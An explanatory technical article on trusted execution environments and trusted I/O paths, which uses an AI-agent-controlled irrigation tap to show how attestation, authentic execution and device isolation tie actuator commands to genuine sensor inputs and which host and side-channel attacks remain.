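# Trusted input and output paths for AI agents: tying actions to attested policy decisions in trusted execution environments

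## Enclaves, attestation and the path from sensor to actuator

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer. The hardware is designed to stop the operating system and other software from reading or changing the code and data inside it. People use TEEs to run sensitive programs on machines they do not fully control, such as a rented cloud server, or on machines that also run a lot of other people's software, such as a phone.

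An AI agent is a program that lets a language model work through a task in several steps. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, such as sending a payment, reading a file or closing a valve. Putting the agent in a TEE protects its code and memory, but the payment system and the valve are outside the TEE. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for agents, sketches a design in which the model, its local memory, its credentials and the checks on its tool calls share one protected environment. Storage, online services, tools and other input and output paths stay outside it, or only partly inside. A trusted I/O path is meant to close part of that gap. It is a connection between a program in a TEE and a sensor, actuator or other device, protected so that the machine's unprotected software cannot forge or alter it.

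### One action from end to end

*End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (Scopelliti, Pouyanrad and colleagues, 2022) uses a farm as its running example. Sensors measure soil moisture, and a controller shuts off the water when the soil stays saturated for too long. The paper's controller is a few lines of fixed code, but suppose an AI agent manages the water instead. The table below follows one action step by step, and its last column lists what the host could do at each step if nothing protected it. The host is the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and all other unprotected software on the machine.

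| Step | On the farm | What an unchecked host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Input arrives | A sensor reports wet soil, or a flood warning comes in over the network | Read the data, change it, hold it back, replay an old reading or invent a new one |
| The model proposes an action | The model reads the input along with its earlier context and proposes a tool call to close the tap | Read the context; alter the model, its instructions or its proposal |
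| The policy engine decides | Ordinary, non-AI code applies fixed rules: the agent may close the tap at any time but open it only at night | Skip the check, swap the rules or turn a refusal into an approval |
| Dispatch | Software releases the approved command to the device | Drop, delay, repeat or replace the command |
| The actuator acts | A driver writes a value to the valve's controller and the valve turns; an online service would carry out the request on its own server | Write to the valve directly, with no approval at all, or return a false confirmation |

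A TEE can protect the model's work and the policy check from the host, but the input and output at either end are harder to protect. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, sets out the threats that Linux developers should assume when the kernel runs in a protected virtual machine. The host keeps full control of data in transit between the virtual machine and its devices, so it can attack the data's confidentiality, integrity or freshness (whether the data is current). It can also supply well-formed but harmful input, such as predictable "random" numbers or a false time of day. By setting a false time, the host could get around a rule that lets the agent open the tap only at night.

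Even with a flawless TEE, the host keeps some control. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protected virtual machines, explains that the hypervisor still decides when the protected machine runs and can end it at any time, so AMD's design does not guarantee availability. Scopelliti and colleagues likewise accept that an attacker can suppress network messages. At best, these protections block false commands without ensuring that genuine ones arrive, which is a serious limitation for a tap that has to close in a flood.

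### What a TEE isolates

TEEs have no single accepted definition, according to *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 31 designs. Most designs aim to provide one or more of four protections: a launch that an outsider can verify, isolation while the program runs, secure access to devices, and secure storage. Secure access to devices is the least common, and most of the 31 designs lack it.

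Hardware can isolate a running program in two main ways. It can check each memory access against a set of permissions and block access from outside the program, or it can encrypt the memory so that an outsider who reads it gets only ciphertext. Many TEEs do both, because permission checks inside the processor do not stop someone who taps the wires between the processor and the memory chips. The protected program or module is called an enclave, and the main families of TEE differ mostly in how large an enclave they protect.

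- Arm TrustZone, common in phones and embedded devices, divides the processor into a secure world and a normal world. The processor runs in one of them at a time, and a small monitor program handles the switch. TrustZone can also reserve memory regions and peripherals for the secure world.
- Intel SGX, which reached the market in October 2015, lets an ordinary application set aside part of its own memory as an enclave. The processor blocks all access from outside and encrypts the contents on their way to the memory chips.
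- Confidential virtual machines, such as those that Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP provide, protect a whole virtual machine, operating system included. This suits a complete agent service better than SGX does, at the price of more software inside the boundary.
- Research TEEs for microcontrollers, such as Sancus and TrustLite, bring enclaves to the kind of small chip that sits beside a sensor or a motor. Sancus puts isolation and measurement entirely in hardware and needs no trusted software beneath the enclave.

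Each of these still depends on some components working correctly for its guarantee to hold. Those components make up the trusted computing base, and a smaller base leaves fewer places where a mistake could break the guarantee. The term goes back at least to the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, which defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy.

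For SEV-SNP, Asad and colleagues list what must still be trusted: AMD's manufacturing and key management, the firmware of the chip's security processor, the cryptography, the customer's own program, and whoever physically keeps the machine, since that party could attack the chip or its wiring directly. In a public cloud, the same company usually keeps the machine and operates the hypervisor. The design thus assumes that a company may attack through its software but will not physically tamper with the machine. Researchers have since demonstrated practical physical attacks on current TEEs.

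### Measurement and remote attestation

Isolation alone does not show a remote user which program is in the TEE, or whether there is a TEE at all. Remote attestation provides evidence of both. It begins with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration that the machine loads into the TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint that, in practice, changes whenever the code changes. With SGX, the processor computes the hash as it loads the enclave. With SEV-SNP, a separate security processor on the same chip measures the virtual machine's initial contents.

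Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for attestation, distinguish the attester, which produces evidence about itself, from the verifier, which checks that evidence, and the relying party, which acts on the result. One organisation can hold several of these roles. When the verifier issues a challenge, the exchange goes like this:

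1. The verifier picks an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and sends it to the attester.
2. Protected hardware or firmware on the attester puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it. On SEV-SNP the signing key derives from fuses that AMD set when it made the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, to establish that a genuine chip produced the report. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out an old report.
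4. The verifier compares the measurement with its reference values, the measurements of code it already accepts, and applies any further rules, for instance about firmware versions.
5. The relying party receives the result and decides what to do with it: release a secret key, open a connection, accept a command.

The enclave can also include its own public key in the report. The signature then covers that key, so anyone who has checked the report can set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave. Without the key, the verifier would know that a good enclave exists but not whether it was communicating with that enclave.

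Birkholz and colleagues describe a use similar to the farm example. A controller attached to dangerous equipment in a power grid or chemical plant acts as the relying party and accepts commands only from a device or application that has passed attestation. For agents, *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) extends attestation beyond the program, so that the report also covers measurements of the model, the agent's policy and the user's input.

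A measurement identifies code but does not show that the code is sound. Asad and colleagues point out that a virtual machine image with a backdoor produces a valid report, so the verifier must already know which measurements belong to sound software. A launch measurement also covers only the program as the machine loaded it. What an agent has read since then heavily affects its behaviour but is not in the measurement. Freshness is approximate too. The nonce shows that the report was signed after the challenge, but Birkholz and colleagues note that the values in it may be older than the signature, and that the attester's state may change immediately afterwards. Many TEEs have no clock of their own and rely on one that the host can set.

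### Why isolating a program does not isolate its devices

*Fortress* (Yuhala, Ménétrey and colleagues, 2023), a paper on protecting microphones and cameras, describes the two main ways software exchanges data with devices. In memory-mapped I/O, the device's registers, small storage cells that control it or hold its data, appear at ordinary memory addresses. A program sends a number to a valve's controller by storing it at one address, and gets a sensor's latest reading by loading from another. In direct memory access (DMA), the device moves data into or out of main memory without going through the processor, and an interrupt then signals that the transfer is complete. DMA suits bulk data such as sound or video.

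The device driver normally controls both mechanisms, and the driver is normally part of the host operating system. The host therefore handles each sensor reading before the enclave receives it and each command after the enclave issues it. The host can also write a value to the valve's address itself, and the valve's controller cannot identify which program wrote it.

The isolation that protects an enclave also shuts out devices. An ordinary device cannot use DMA on a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so data has to pass through an unprotected shared area called a bounce buffer. *CVM-Store* (2026) describes the process. The virtual machine encrypts outgoing data and copies it to the buffer, where the hypervisor or the device picks it up. Incoming data is placed in the buffer, and the virtual machine copies it back and decrypts it. The restriction also applies to the graphics processors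 that run AI models. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, lists the GPU's lack of direct access to private memory among the current design's limitations.

Encryption protects data that passes through the host to a disk, because the virtual machine that encrypted the data later decrypts it. It also protects network traffic if the other end holds a key. A cheap moisture sensor or a relay on a valve usually holds no key. *SGXIO* (Weiser and Werner, 2017) describes this as the main obstacle to using SGX with everyday hardware, most of which cannot encrypt its traffic. The data for such a device therefore sits unencrypted in a register or buffer that the host can reach.

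Guarding only the protected device is not enough either. Weiser and Werner consider a host that configures an unrelated device so that its addresses overlap with the protected device's, uses DMA from another device, or fakes an interrupt. Device channels can also give the host a way into the enclave. Intel's security specification for Linux under TDX includes memory-mapped I/O and shared memory among the routes by which malicious input can exploit a carelessly written driver and give the host control of the protected kernel. The first remedy it lists is to disable most drivers.

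Hardware makers are extending the trust boundary to devices through TDISP, a protocol in which a device proves its identity, encrypts its link and may then access private memory directly. Both the processor and the device must support TDISP, and according to *CVM-Store* it was not yet widely available in commercial products in 2026. Other designs let only protected code use the device, as TrustZone can.

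### From the login prompt to the motor

The problem of an untrustworthy go-between and the term "trusted path" both predate TEEs. The Orange Book used the term for a direct link between a person at a terminal and the system's trusted computing base. Only the person or the trusted computing base could activate the path, and untrusted software could not imitate it. The standard worry was a program that drew a fake login screen to collect passwords. Windows NT countered this with Ctrl-Alt-Del, which always brought up the genuine login prompt.

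Weiser and Werner designed a trusted path between SGX enclaves and a user's keyboard and screen. In their example, a customer banks online using a computer with an infected operating system, and both the customer and the bank want assurance about what the customer typed and saw. They excluded physical attacks because an attacker at the keyboard can impersonate the user without breaking the path's protections. By 2022, according to Schneider and colleagues, the term also covered the secure channel between an enclave and a device, with or without a user at the other end.

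The wider meaning changes who has to do the checking. A person who knows about Ctrl-Alt-Del can press it before typing a password, but nobody is beside a valve to make a similar check. The device, or protected code or hardware next to it, therefore has to establish where a command came from.

### Four separate questions

Suppose the farm's tap opens one night and the owner wants to know whether it should have. The owner has four things to find out, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

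The readings the agent used have to come from the real sensors, unaltered and recent. An attestation report on the agent does not establish this, because a genuine enclave will process an invented reading just as it would a true one.

Attestation is the right tool for checking whether the approved code made the decision. It can show that the expected agent and policy engine were loaded in a genuine TEE, provided that the TEE has not been compromised.

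Another question is whether the device received the exact command that the policy engine approved. The host may have altered the command before it reached the valve, repeated it an hour later, or opened the valve with a command that the policy engine never received. The authentic execution approach of Scopelliti and colleagues addresses this question and the two about inputs and code with a single guarantee that any physical output can be explained by real inputs and the program's source code.

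The agent's decision can be wrong even when every check passes. The agent may have flooded the field by opening the valve after a neighbour sent it a message asking for water. The message was genuine, the code was approved, the rules allowed opening at night, and the command reached the valve unchanged.

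## How an output can be traced to authentic inputs

When the farm's tap moves, the owner may want to trace the movement back to the soil readings behind it. Scopelliti and colleagues built a framework for this and call the property it provides authentic execution. Noorman, Mühlberg and Piessens introduced the idea in *Authentic execution of distributed event-driven applications with a small TCB* (2017) and built a prototype on Sancus, the TEE for small microcontrollers. In their abstract, they promised that the application's source code allowed every output. Scopelliti and colleagues, who published the journal version of their paper in 2023, also promise that the code acted on an authentic trace of inputs, and their software runs on Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone as well as Sancus.

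### What the guarantee covers

The framework suits applications made up of several small programs that react to events. An event can be physical, such as a moisture reading, a timer tick or a valve turning, or it can be a message from one program to another. The programs run on machines called nodes, which belong to an infrastructure provider and may run applications for several customers at once. The customer who installs an application is called its deployer.

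If the deployer controls an output device and observes a series of physical outputs from it, the guarantee is that an unbroken series of physical inputs occurred at each of the application's input devices, and that the source code produces those outputs from those inputs. The guarantee applies from when the deployer gains control of the output device until the deployer gives it up. It is meant to hold even if an attacker controls the operating system on every node and the network between them, and loads other programs onto the same nodes.

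The inference runs only from outputs to inputs. A closed tap shows that the sensors reported wet soil, but wet soil does not ensure that the tap will close. The guarantee also concerns what the source code does, which may differ from what its programmer intended, so if a bug closes the tap during a drought, the closure is still authentic. If a neural network makes the decision, an output "explained by the code" may still be hard to understand.

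### Modules, keys and nonces

The programmer writes the application as a set of modules with named inputs and outputs, and each module runs in its own enclave. Each input has a handler, which is code that runs when an event arrives. A separate file, the deployment descriptor, lists which node each module runs on and which output feeds which input.

The compiler then adds the security code. It gives each module three entry points, the only places where outside software can start the module's code:

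- Attest answers a challenge from the deployer and so provides evidence of which code is running.
- SetKey installs the key for a connection to another module.
- HandleInput receives an event, checks it and, if it is genuine, runs the handler.

The host can call HandleInput with any arguments, but it cannot jump directly to the line that closes the tap, because the handlers are not entry points.

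Each module shares a secret, the module key, with its deployer. On Sancus, the hardware derives a key for each software vendor from a key unique to the node, then derives the module key from the vendor's key, the module's code and the module's position in memory. Altered code gets a different key, so a module that uses the right key to answer the deployer's challenge must contain the right code. The deployer doesn't need a separate signed report.

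TrustZone's specification has no remote attestation, so Scopelliti and colleagues built a similar scheme for it:

$$\text{vendor key} = \mathrm{KDF}(\text{device key} \parallel \text{vendor identifier})$$

$$\text{module key} = \mathrm{KDF}(\text{vendor key} \parallel \text{hash of the module})$$

KDF is a key derivation function, here the hash function SHA-256, and the two bars mean that one value follows the other. The deployer has the vendor key and the module's hash, so it can compute the same module key and check the answer. A leaked device key compromises every module on that device, while a leaked vendor key exposes only that vendor's modules on it. With SGX, the deployer and the enclave instead agree on a module key during the usual attestation exchange.

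Once the modules have passed attestation, the deployer creates a separate key for each connection between them. The deployer encrypts this connection key under each end's module key and sends each encrypted copy to SetKey at that end. The modules never attest one another. Holding the connection key is enough, because the deployer gives it only to modules that have passed attestation.

Each end also keeps a nonce for the connection, here a counter that goes up by one with every event. A moisture reading then travels like this:

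1. The sending module encrypts the reading, using the connection key and the current nonce, and attaches an authentication tag. Only someone with the key can compute a correct tag. The module then increases its nonce.
2. The event manager, an unprotected program on the node, carries the encrypted event to the receiving module and passes it to HandleInput along with the connection's number, which is not secret.
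3. HandleInput looks up the connection and tries to decrypt the event with that connection's key and the nonce it expects next.
4. If the tag is correct, the module runs the handler and increases its own nonce. Otherwise it ignores the event.

The receiver rejects an altered event because the tag no longer matches, and an old or reordered one because the nonce is wrong. In the published pseudo-code, if an event goes missing, the sender's counter advances but the receiver's does not, so the receiver rejects every later event until the deployer installs a new key. The host can therefore cut a connection short, but it cannot delete one reading from the middle and let the later ones through. This is why the guarantee can refer to an unbroken series of inputs from each device.

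### What the devices and their owner must provide

The keys protect messages between modules. To connect those messages to the physical world, the framework relies on driver modules, protected programs that each have sole control of a device. An output driver turns messages into physical signals, and an input driver turns signals into messages. Scopelliti and colleagues set four requirements for devices and their drivers:

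- IO1: The provider has connected each device to the right pins, so that it appears at the memory address its driver uses.
- IO2: The deployer can check by attestation that the application module alone controls the driver and that the driver alone controls the device.
- IO3: From the moment the microcontroller starts, only authenticated drivers can take control of devices, and they never release it.
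- IO4: An output driver acts only when the application module asks it to, and an input driver reports only what physically happened.

Another four concern deployment:

- D1: The deployer and the provider communicate over a secure channel.
- D2: The provider makes sure that the genuine driver is running before granting anyone access to it.
- D3: The provider keeps the drivers' keys secret and reserves the device for the deployer until the deployer releases it or an agreed period ends.
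- D4: An old message that once granted control of a driver no longer works.

Several applications can read the same sensor. In the farm example, a second application collects the same moisture readings for a display. But an output device, such as a tap, must have only one controlling module at a time, or nobody could tell which application caused an output. On Sancus, a driver module has sole control of a device because the device's registers are inside the module's private memory.

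Attestation cannot establish IO1, because a measurement identifies code, not wiring. If an installer connects a lamp to the pins meant for the tap, the driver still passes attestation because its code is correct, but a genuine command to close the tap switches the lamp instead. The deployer therefore has to trust the provider to have wired the equipment properly.

The provider also holds the drivers' keys and decides who gets control of each device. The framework thus excludes the provider's operating systems from the trusted computing base but still requires trust in the provider. This may suit a farm that owns its sensors and valves, but it is less suitable for someone who wants a TEE because they distrust the company that runs the equipment.

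### Replay after a reset

D4 is the hardest requirement to meet on a small microcontroller because of how a deployer obtains a driver. The deployer requests the current nonce from the tap's driver, then sends that nonce and a new connection key to the provider. The provider checks that no other customer holds the driver, encrypts the nonce and connection key with the driver's module key, and returns the encrypted message, which the deployer forwards to the driver. If the nonce matches the one in the driver's memory, the driver stores the connection key, accepts only commands that use it from then on, and sends the deployer a confirmation. Only the genuine driver could have decrypted the connection key, so the confirmation shows that the deployer has control.

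The permission passes through the host, which can keep a copy. The copy is useless while the driver keeps running, because the driver now accepts only a newer nonce. But a reset wipes the driver's memory. If the driver took its nonces from a simple counter, the counter would restart, and the driver could again accept the nonce in an old permission. The host could then use that permission to give control of the tap back to a customer whose access had ended. If an old connection key were also reused, recordings of old commands could work again, so the deployer has to use new connection keys after every reset.

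Software that receives an output, such as a database, can check whether a message is fresh and reject an old one. Physical outputs have stricter requirements because nothing between a driver and the valve it controls makes that check.

Scopelliti and colleagues give two remedies. The driver could keep its nonce in protected storage that survives a reset, or it could pick a random nonce each time. Sancus has neither protected permanent storage nor a random number generator, and they left the problem to future work. Of the three platforms, Sancus is the only one on which the framework controls physical devices, so the published prototype's guarantee has a gap if an attacker can reset the node.

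A reset also erases the memory of application modules, so the deployer has to load and attest them again and install new connection keys. An attacker might restore an old configuration of the application by replaying setup messages, but the restored modules cannot operate any device if the drivers reject old permissions.

### Working back from a closed tap

The flood detector has three modules. Two field modules, on separate nodes, each receive readings from a moisture sensor and ticks from a timer. A tap module on another node controls the water supply.

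When a reading reaches the saturation threshold, the field module marks its patch of soil as flooded and then counts timer ticks. If a reading falls below the threshold, the module clears the mark and resets the count to zero. If the count passes a fixed maximum, the module sends a flood report to the tap module. The tap module closes the tap once it has received a flood report from each field module.

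Suppose the owner finds the tap closed. The security argument goes backwards from there:

1. Only the tap's driver can operate the tap, so the driver closed it. This step relies on IO1 to IO3.
2. The driver acts only on request, and only the tap module can send it valid requests, so the tap module asked for the closure. This relies on IO4 and on D1 to D4.
3. The tap module sends that request only from inside a handler, and HandleInput runs a handler only for an authenticated event. The source code requires reports from both field modules, so both sent one.
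4. A field module sends a flood report only after a saturated reading and enough timer ticks. HandleInput authenticated those events as well, so they came from the drivers of the sensor and the timer.
5. Input drivers report only what physically happened, again by IO4. Both sensors therefore measured saturated soil.

A longer chain of modules would only add more steps like the third and fourth. The chain has to end at physical inputs because the framework accepts only physical inputs and other modules' outputs as events. The table shows where attempts to fake the chain would fail.

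| What the attacker tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Invent a saturated reading | The field module's HandleInput rejects it, since the attacker lacks the key for the sensor's connection |
| Resend last week's saturated reading | The same check rejects it because the nonce is old |
| Invent timer ticks, so that a brief flood seems to last | The field module's HandleInput rejects them, since the timer's connection has its own key |
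| Present a report from field module 1 as one from field module 2 | The tap module's HandleInput tries the key for field module 2, and decryption fails |
| Jump directly to the code that closes the tap | The TEE blocks it, because that code is not an entry point |
| Load an altered field module | It fails attestation, so the deployer gives it no connection keys |
| Obtain the tap's driver for another application | The provider refuses, and the driver accepts only permissions encrypted with its own module key |
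| Write to the tap's register directly | The driver has held sole control of the register since the node started |
| Hold back a genuine event | Nothing |

Holding back events can keep the tap open, but it can also make the tap close when the field is dry. Suppose the soil floods briefly and then dries, so the sensor sends a saturated reading followed by a dry one. The host delivers the first reading and holds back the second, but lets all the timer's ticks through. The field module keeps counting as if the soil were still flooded, and eventually sends a report. If the host does the same at the other sensor, the tap closes. Every event was real and neither device's series had a gap, so this closure appears to satisfy the definition of authentic execution.

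A closed tap therefore shows that both sensors measured saturated soil at some point and that enough ticks followed, but not that the soil stayed saturated in between. In the printed pseudo-code, the tap module also never clears its record of a flood report, so the two reports could come from different floods. A programmer could fix that with another handler, and could reduce the problem of missing readings by having the sensor report at regular intervals and treating a missed report as a fault.

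The argument also depends on assumptions beyond the eight requirements. The compiler must translate the source code correctly, because attestation identifies the compiled program while the guarantee is about the source. The TEE and the cryptography must work, the keys must not be leaked, and the computer on which the deployer compiles and attests the modules must be trustworthy. Scopelliti and colleagues provide a formalisation and a proof sketch, and leave a fuller formal treatment to future work.

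The guarantee covers what must have happened but does not itself produce a record of it. An owner would still need the application to store the relevant events to get a decision trace, which is a linked record of the inputs, policy decision and command behind an action.

### The smart-home test

To test the framework, Scopelliti and colleagues built a small smart home using three kinds of TEE. A web application ran in SGX on an Intel mini-computer, and a gateway that managed the home ran in TrustZone on an Arm board. Three Sancus microcontrollers, 16-bit chips running at 8 MHz, acted as a temperature sensor, a thermostat and a light switch. LEDs represented the heating and the lights.

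In the main test, a user switched on the lights through the web application. The command went through the gateway to the light switch, which lit its LED, and a confirmation came back the same way. The round trip averaged 432.62 milliseconds over 110 runs.

| Part of the round trip | Average time (ms) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SPONGENT encryption in software | 208.62 | 48.2% |
| Entering and leaving enclaves | 72.81 | 16.8% |
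| AES encryption | 67.03 | 15.5% |
| Network | 31.40 | 7.3% |
| Secure I/O | 12.35 | 2.9% |
| SPONGENT encryption in hardware | 0.34 | 0.1% |
| Other | 40.07 | 9.3% |

Cryptography took about 64% of the time, mainly because the platforms have no fast algorithm in common. Sancus has hardware for SPONGENT, a lightweight algorithm for small chips, but none for AES, the usual standard. The gateway therefore had to run SPONGENT in software to communicate with the light switch. Its AES operations were also slow because each one required a fixed setup time of roughly 30 milliseconds under TrustZone. The secure I/O step took only 12.35 milliseconds, including sending the message to the LED's driver and lighting the LED.

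A half-second delay is acceptable for a light switch, and probably for an irrigation tap. Scopelliti and colleagues warn that it may be too long for real-time applications, which might need hardware support for all the cryptography. Their code was unoptimised and ran in debug mode, so a finished product should be faster.

Replacing a module took between three and six seconds, but most of this can happen while the old module is still running. The application loses its connection only while the deployer installs new keys. Installing them took from 0.25 seconds for the temperature sensor to 1.28 seconds for the gateway, or roughly 150 milliseconds per connection.

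Only the Sancus nodes had protected physical I/O. SGX does not allow a device to be mapped into an enclave for direct memory access, so an SGX module can reach devices only by exchanging messages with other nodes. The framework did not yet use TrustZone's ability to reserve devices for protected code. The test also provides more evidence about outputs than inputs, because the temperature sensor was simulated and the timed command began with a web request. The user authenticated that request with a secret token over an encrypted connection.

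The framework also reduced the amount of code that the deployer has to trust. On Sancus, the trusted software came to 838 lines, including 41 in the three application modules. The enclaves kept the other 11,025 lines, or 92.9% of the code, out of the trusted part. For SGX and TrustZone, the reported reduction is 99.9%, but this compares the trusted code with all 700 million lines of the Debian Linux distribution, most of which a given machine never runs, so the absolute figures are more useful. The SGX module depended on more than 43,000 trusted lines, and the TrustZone module on about 287,000, nearly all of them in TrustZone's own small operating system. These counts exclude compilers and standard libraries.

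### What the guarantee leaves out

Scopelliti and colleagues do not promise availability. Three of them had also worked on Aion (Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2021), which addresses part of that problem by guaranteeing real-time execution for enclaves. Combined with authentic execution, Aion could let a module shut equipment down when an expected event fails to arrive, but it could not make the event arrive. Confidentiality is also only partial, because encryption hides the contents of events but not when they occur. On the farm, the timing of a command to the tap may reveal to an attacker what the command was.

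Physical attacks are also out of scope. An attacker who breaks the hardware of one node can impersonate every module on it. If that node runs the tap module, the attacker controls the tap. If it runs only one sensor's module, the attacker could stop the tap from closing but could not close it without a report from the other field, because the tap module waits for reports from both. A compromised node can also keep using its keys until someone revokes them. For road vehicles, *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues) presents a formally verified way for a vehicle to revoke its own credentials with the help of a trusted component.

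The most serious exclusion turned out to be side channels, which leak protected information through indirect signs such as timing. Scopelliti and colleagues noted that many known side channels do not apply to chips as simple as Sancus, which has no caches, and left an analysis of their own implementation for later. Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck (2025) carried out such an analysis in *Wait a Cycle* at KU Leuven, where much of the framework originated, and used a timing leak to break the main guarantee.

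The weakness was in the Sancus hardware that checks authentication tags, which compared a tag with the correct value 16 bits at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker could therefore tell from the duration of the check how much of a guessed tag was right, and find a valid tag far more easily than by trying every possibility. The attacker only needed to run unprotected code on the same node, which the framework's attacker model allows. Van Dijck and colleagues reproduced the attack on the published Sancus version of the framework and got a module to accept a forged event as authentic.

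Without the key, the forger cannot choose what the event contains, because the forged ciphertext decrypts to garbage. But garbage may be enough if the receiving module expects a simple flag and treats any nonzero value as "on". In the flood example, such a forgery would break the third step of the argument, because the tap module could act on a report that no field module had sent.

The SGX and TrustZone versions had a similar flaw in software, because their library compared tags with a standard function that also stops at the first difference. Van Dijck and colleagues judged this reliably exploitable on SGX, but carried out their complete attack on Sancus.

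The formal work missed the problem because neither the application's source code nor the definition of authentic execution refers to how long the hardware takes to compare two tags. Other formally verified designs for small chips have had similar problems. *Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) reports attacks on Sancus and on VRASED, another design with security proofs. *Exceptions Prove the Rule* (Busi, Degano and colleagues) investigates side channels that remained in a provably secure mechanism for handling interrupts.

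Van Dijck and colleagues repaired Sancus by adding a one-bit register that records a mismatch while the hardware checks the rest of the tag, so that every check takes the same time. The repaired processor needs 2,241 storage elements instead of 2,240, and slightly less logic than before. Chips already in use cannot get the new circuit, but the enclave could time each check and add a delay to the short ones, provided that an attacker cannot distinguish the delay from real work by other means, such as interrupts or memory activity.

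## How protected code gains sole control of a device

The argument about the closed tap assumed that only the driver module could operate it. Requirements IO1 to IO4 set out what that control must achieve, but hardware has to provide it. Schneider and colleagues identify two common kinds of trusted path. In a logical path, hardware access rules block all other software from accessing the device. In a cryptographic path, the enclave and the device authenticate each other, then encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange.

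### Access rules and keys

A logical path suits a cheap valve because the valve needs no new features. The valve's register has an address, and the chip accepts writes to that address only from the driver module. The data travels unencrypted, so the chip's internal connections, the wires to the valve and the software that set the access rules must all be trustworthy. Two of the attackers that Schneider and colleagues describe can defeat such a path. One controls the machine's startup software and can set the rules wrongly before any enclave runs. The other attaches hardware to the wires outside the chip and reads or changes the signals.

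A cryptographic path can cross a hostile host and tapped wires because the host and wires carry only protected messages. The device needs a secret key, a means of using it, and some proof that the key belongs to a genuine device, usually a manufacturer's certificate. The device's firmware also becomes part of the trusted computing base. Sole control requires a rule about who may use the device at a given time, as well as keys, because a valve that accepted any authenticated customer could take commands from two at once.

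Many designs combine access rules and keys. Authentic execution uses access rules between each device and its driver module, and connection keys beyond that module. Servers can encrypt the link to a device and use access rules inside the processor and the device.

Whatever the mix, some software or hardware has to set the rules, and much depends on whether anything can change them later.

### Two modules for one device on Sancus

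On Sancus, a driver gains sole control of the tap by placing its private data memory over the tap's registers. Each module has only one contiguous block of this memory, so the driver has nowhere left to store its connection key, nonce or any other variable.

Scopelliti and colleagues therefore split the driver into two modules. A register-access module covers the device's registers and only reads and writes them. It keeps temporary values only in the processor's working registers. A logic module keeps the keys and nonces in ordinary private memory. It decrypts and checks each command, then calls the register-access module to carry it out.

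The host can also call the register-access module, so the module has to check each caller's identity. The Sancus processor records this identity whenever one piece of code calls another, and software cannot forge it. The register-access module compares it with the identity of its logic module and ignores calls from any other code.

Interrupts need a similar check. A button may signal a press by triggering an interrupt, which starts the driver's handler. If the host could start the handler itself, it could fake a press. The processor therefore identifies genuine interrupts the same way it identifies callers, and the driver accepts only those.

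### Peripherals in TrustZone's secure world

TrustZone labels each access on the chip's internal connections as coming from the secure world or the normal world. Controllers in front of memory and peripherals check the label, and startup firmware sets which peripherals belong to the secure world. If the tap's interface belongs to the secure world, the normal operating system cannot write to it, and the tap needs no change.

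This protection applies to the secure world as a whole. TrustZone cannot reserve a device for a single enclave, as von Plata notes in *Extending Keystone for Enclave Exclusive I/O Access* (2025), so the secure world's operating system has to keep its programs apart. Noori and Shepherd (2026), in *SensorGuard-RV*, cite a flaw in Qualcomm's TEE that let one trusted program read data from a serial interface that another had opened for exclusive access. To exploit it, an attacker needed a program inside the secure world.

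Noori and Shepherd also describe a failure in the access rules themselves. On some NXP i.MX chips, insecure controller settings let normal-world software bypass TrustZone's memory protection. The OP-TEE project, which develops an operating system for the secure world, published an advisory in 2021 to clarify the default settings.

Moving a device into the secure world creates a practical problem as well, because its driver has to move too. Ordinary Linux drivers are large and depend on many other parts of the kernel, so a complete copy would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base. Von Plata reviews several ways to reduce it:

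- Guo and a colleague record how an existing driver operates a device and replay those interactions from the secure world. This works for simple devices but not for network cards, whose behaviour depends on the contents of each packet.
- LDR splits a driver in two. A reduced version runs in a sandbox in the secure world, and the rest stays outside.
- RT-TEE uses a minimal trusted driver for simple devices and a sandboxed full driver for complex ones. A monitor checks which devices a program may use and for how long.
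- TrustedGateway takes the network card away from the host before the host starts, and gives the host a virtual card instead. The secure world can then inspect the host's traffic.

### Memory-protection rules on RISC-V

Von Plata's master's thesis, submitted at the University of Lübeck in December 2025, gives enclaves exclusive access to devices without changing the processor. It uses Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V, a royalty-free processor standard. RISC-V chips can have physical memory protection, a short list of rules that set which addresses less privileged software may read, write or execute. If two rules overlap, the earlier one applies.

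A small program called the security monitor runs at the processor's highest privilege level and manages the list. The first rule protects the monitor, the last gives the host access to everything else, and rules for enclaves go in between. The thesis builds on an earlier study by Burmester and von Plata, which treats a device as one more range of addresses to protect:

1. The device tree, a file that describes the machine's hardware, marks the device as secure and disables it for the host.
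2. When the machine starts, the monitor reads this file and adds a rule that blocks access to the device's registers.
3. A driver enclave claims the device and maps its registers into its own address space.
4. Other enclaves send their requests to the driver enclave.

In the earlier study, messages between enclaves passed through the host. Von Plata replaced this with memory that the two enclaves share, and a round trip on a StarFive VisionFive 2 board fell from an average of 45,412 processor cycles to 730. The host still helps to set up the shared memory, and it still decides when the enclaves run, so it can stop them from using the device. (RT-TEE's answer is a secure scheduler, which Keystone lacks.)

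The board has only eight protection rules, and one device with two enclaves uses them all. The monitor, the host, the device and the shared memory use one each, and the two enclaves use two each. Each enclave used three until von Plata changed how Keystone allocates memory, so this setup would not have fit before. No rule is left for a second device, which is a tight limit for a controller that has to read several sensors and operate a valve.

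Von Plata tested the design with an emulated serial device and a real network card. Exclusive access to a device's registers may not give full control of it, as the network card showed. In the earlier study, the host still had to configure some of the card's registers because Keystone's standard runtime, the small operating system inside each enclave, lacked the features to do so. Von Plata tried to replace that runtime with seL4, a small kernel with a formal proof of correctness. The attempt failed because seL4 needs a memory location fixed at build time, whereas Keystone chooses one when it creates the enclave. The card presumably still depends on the host.

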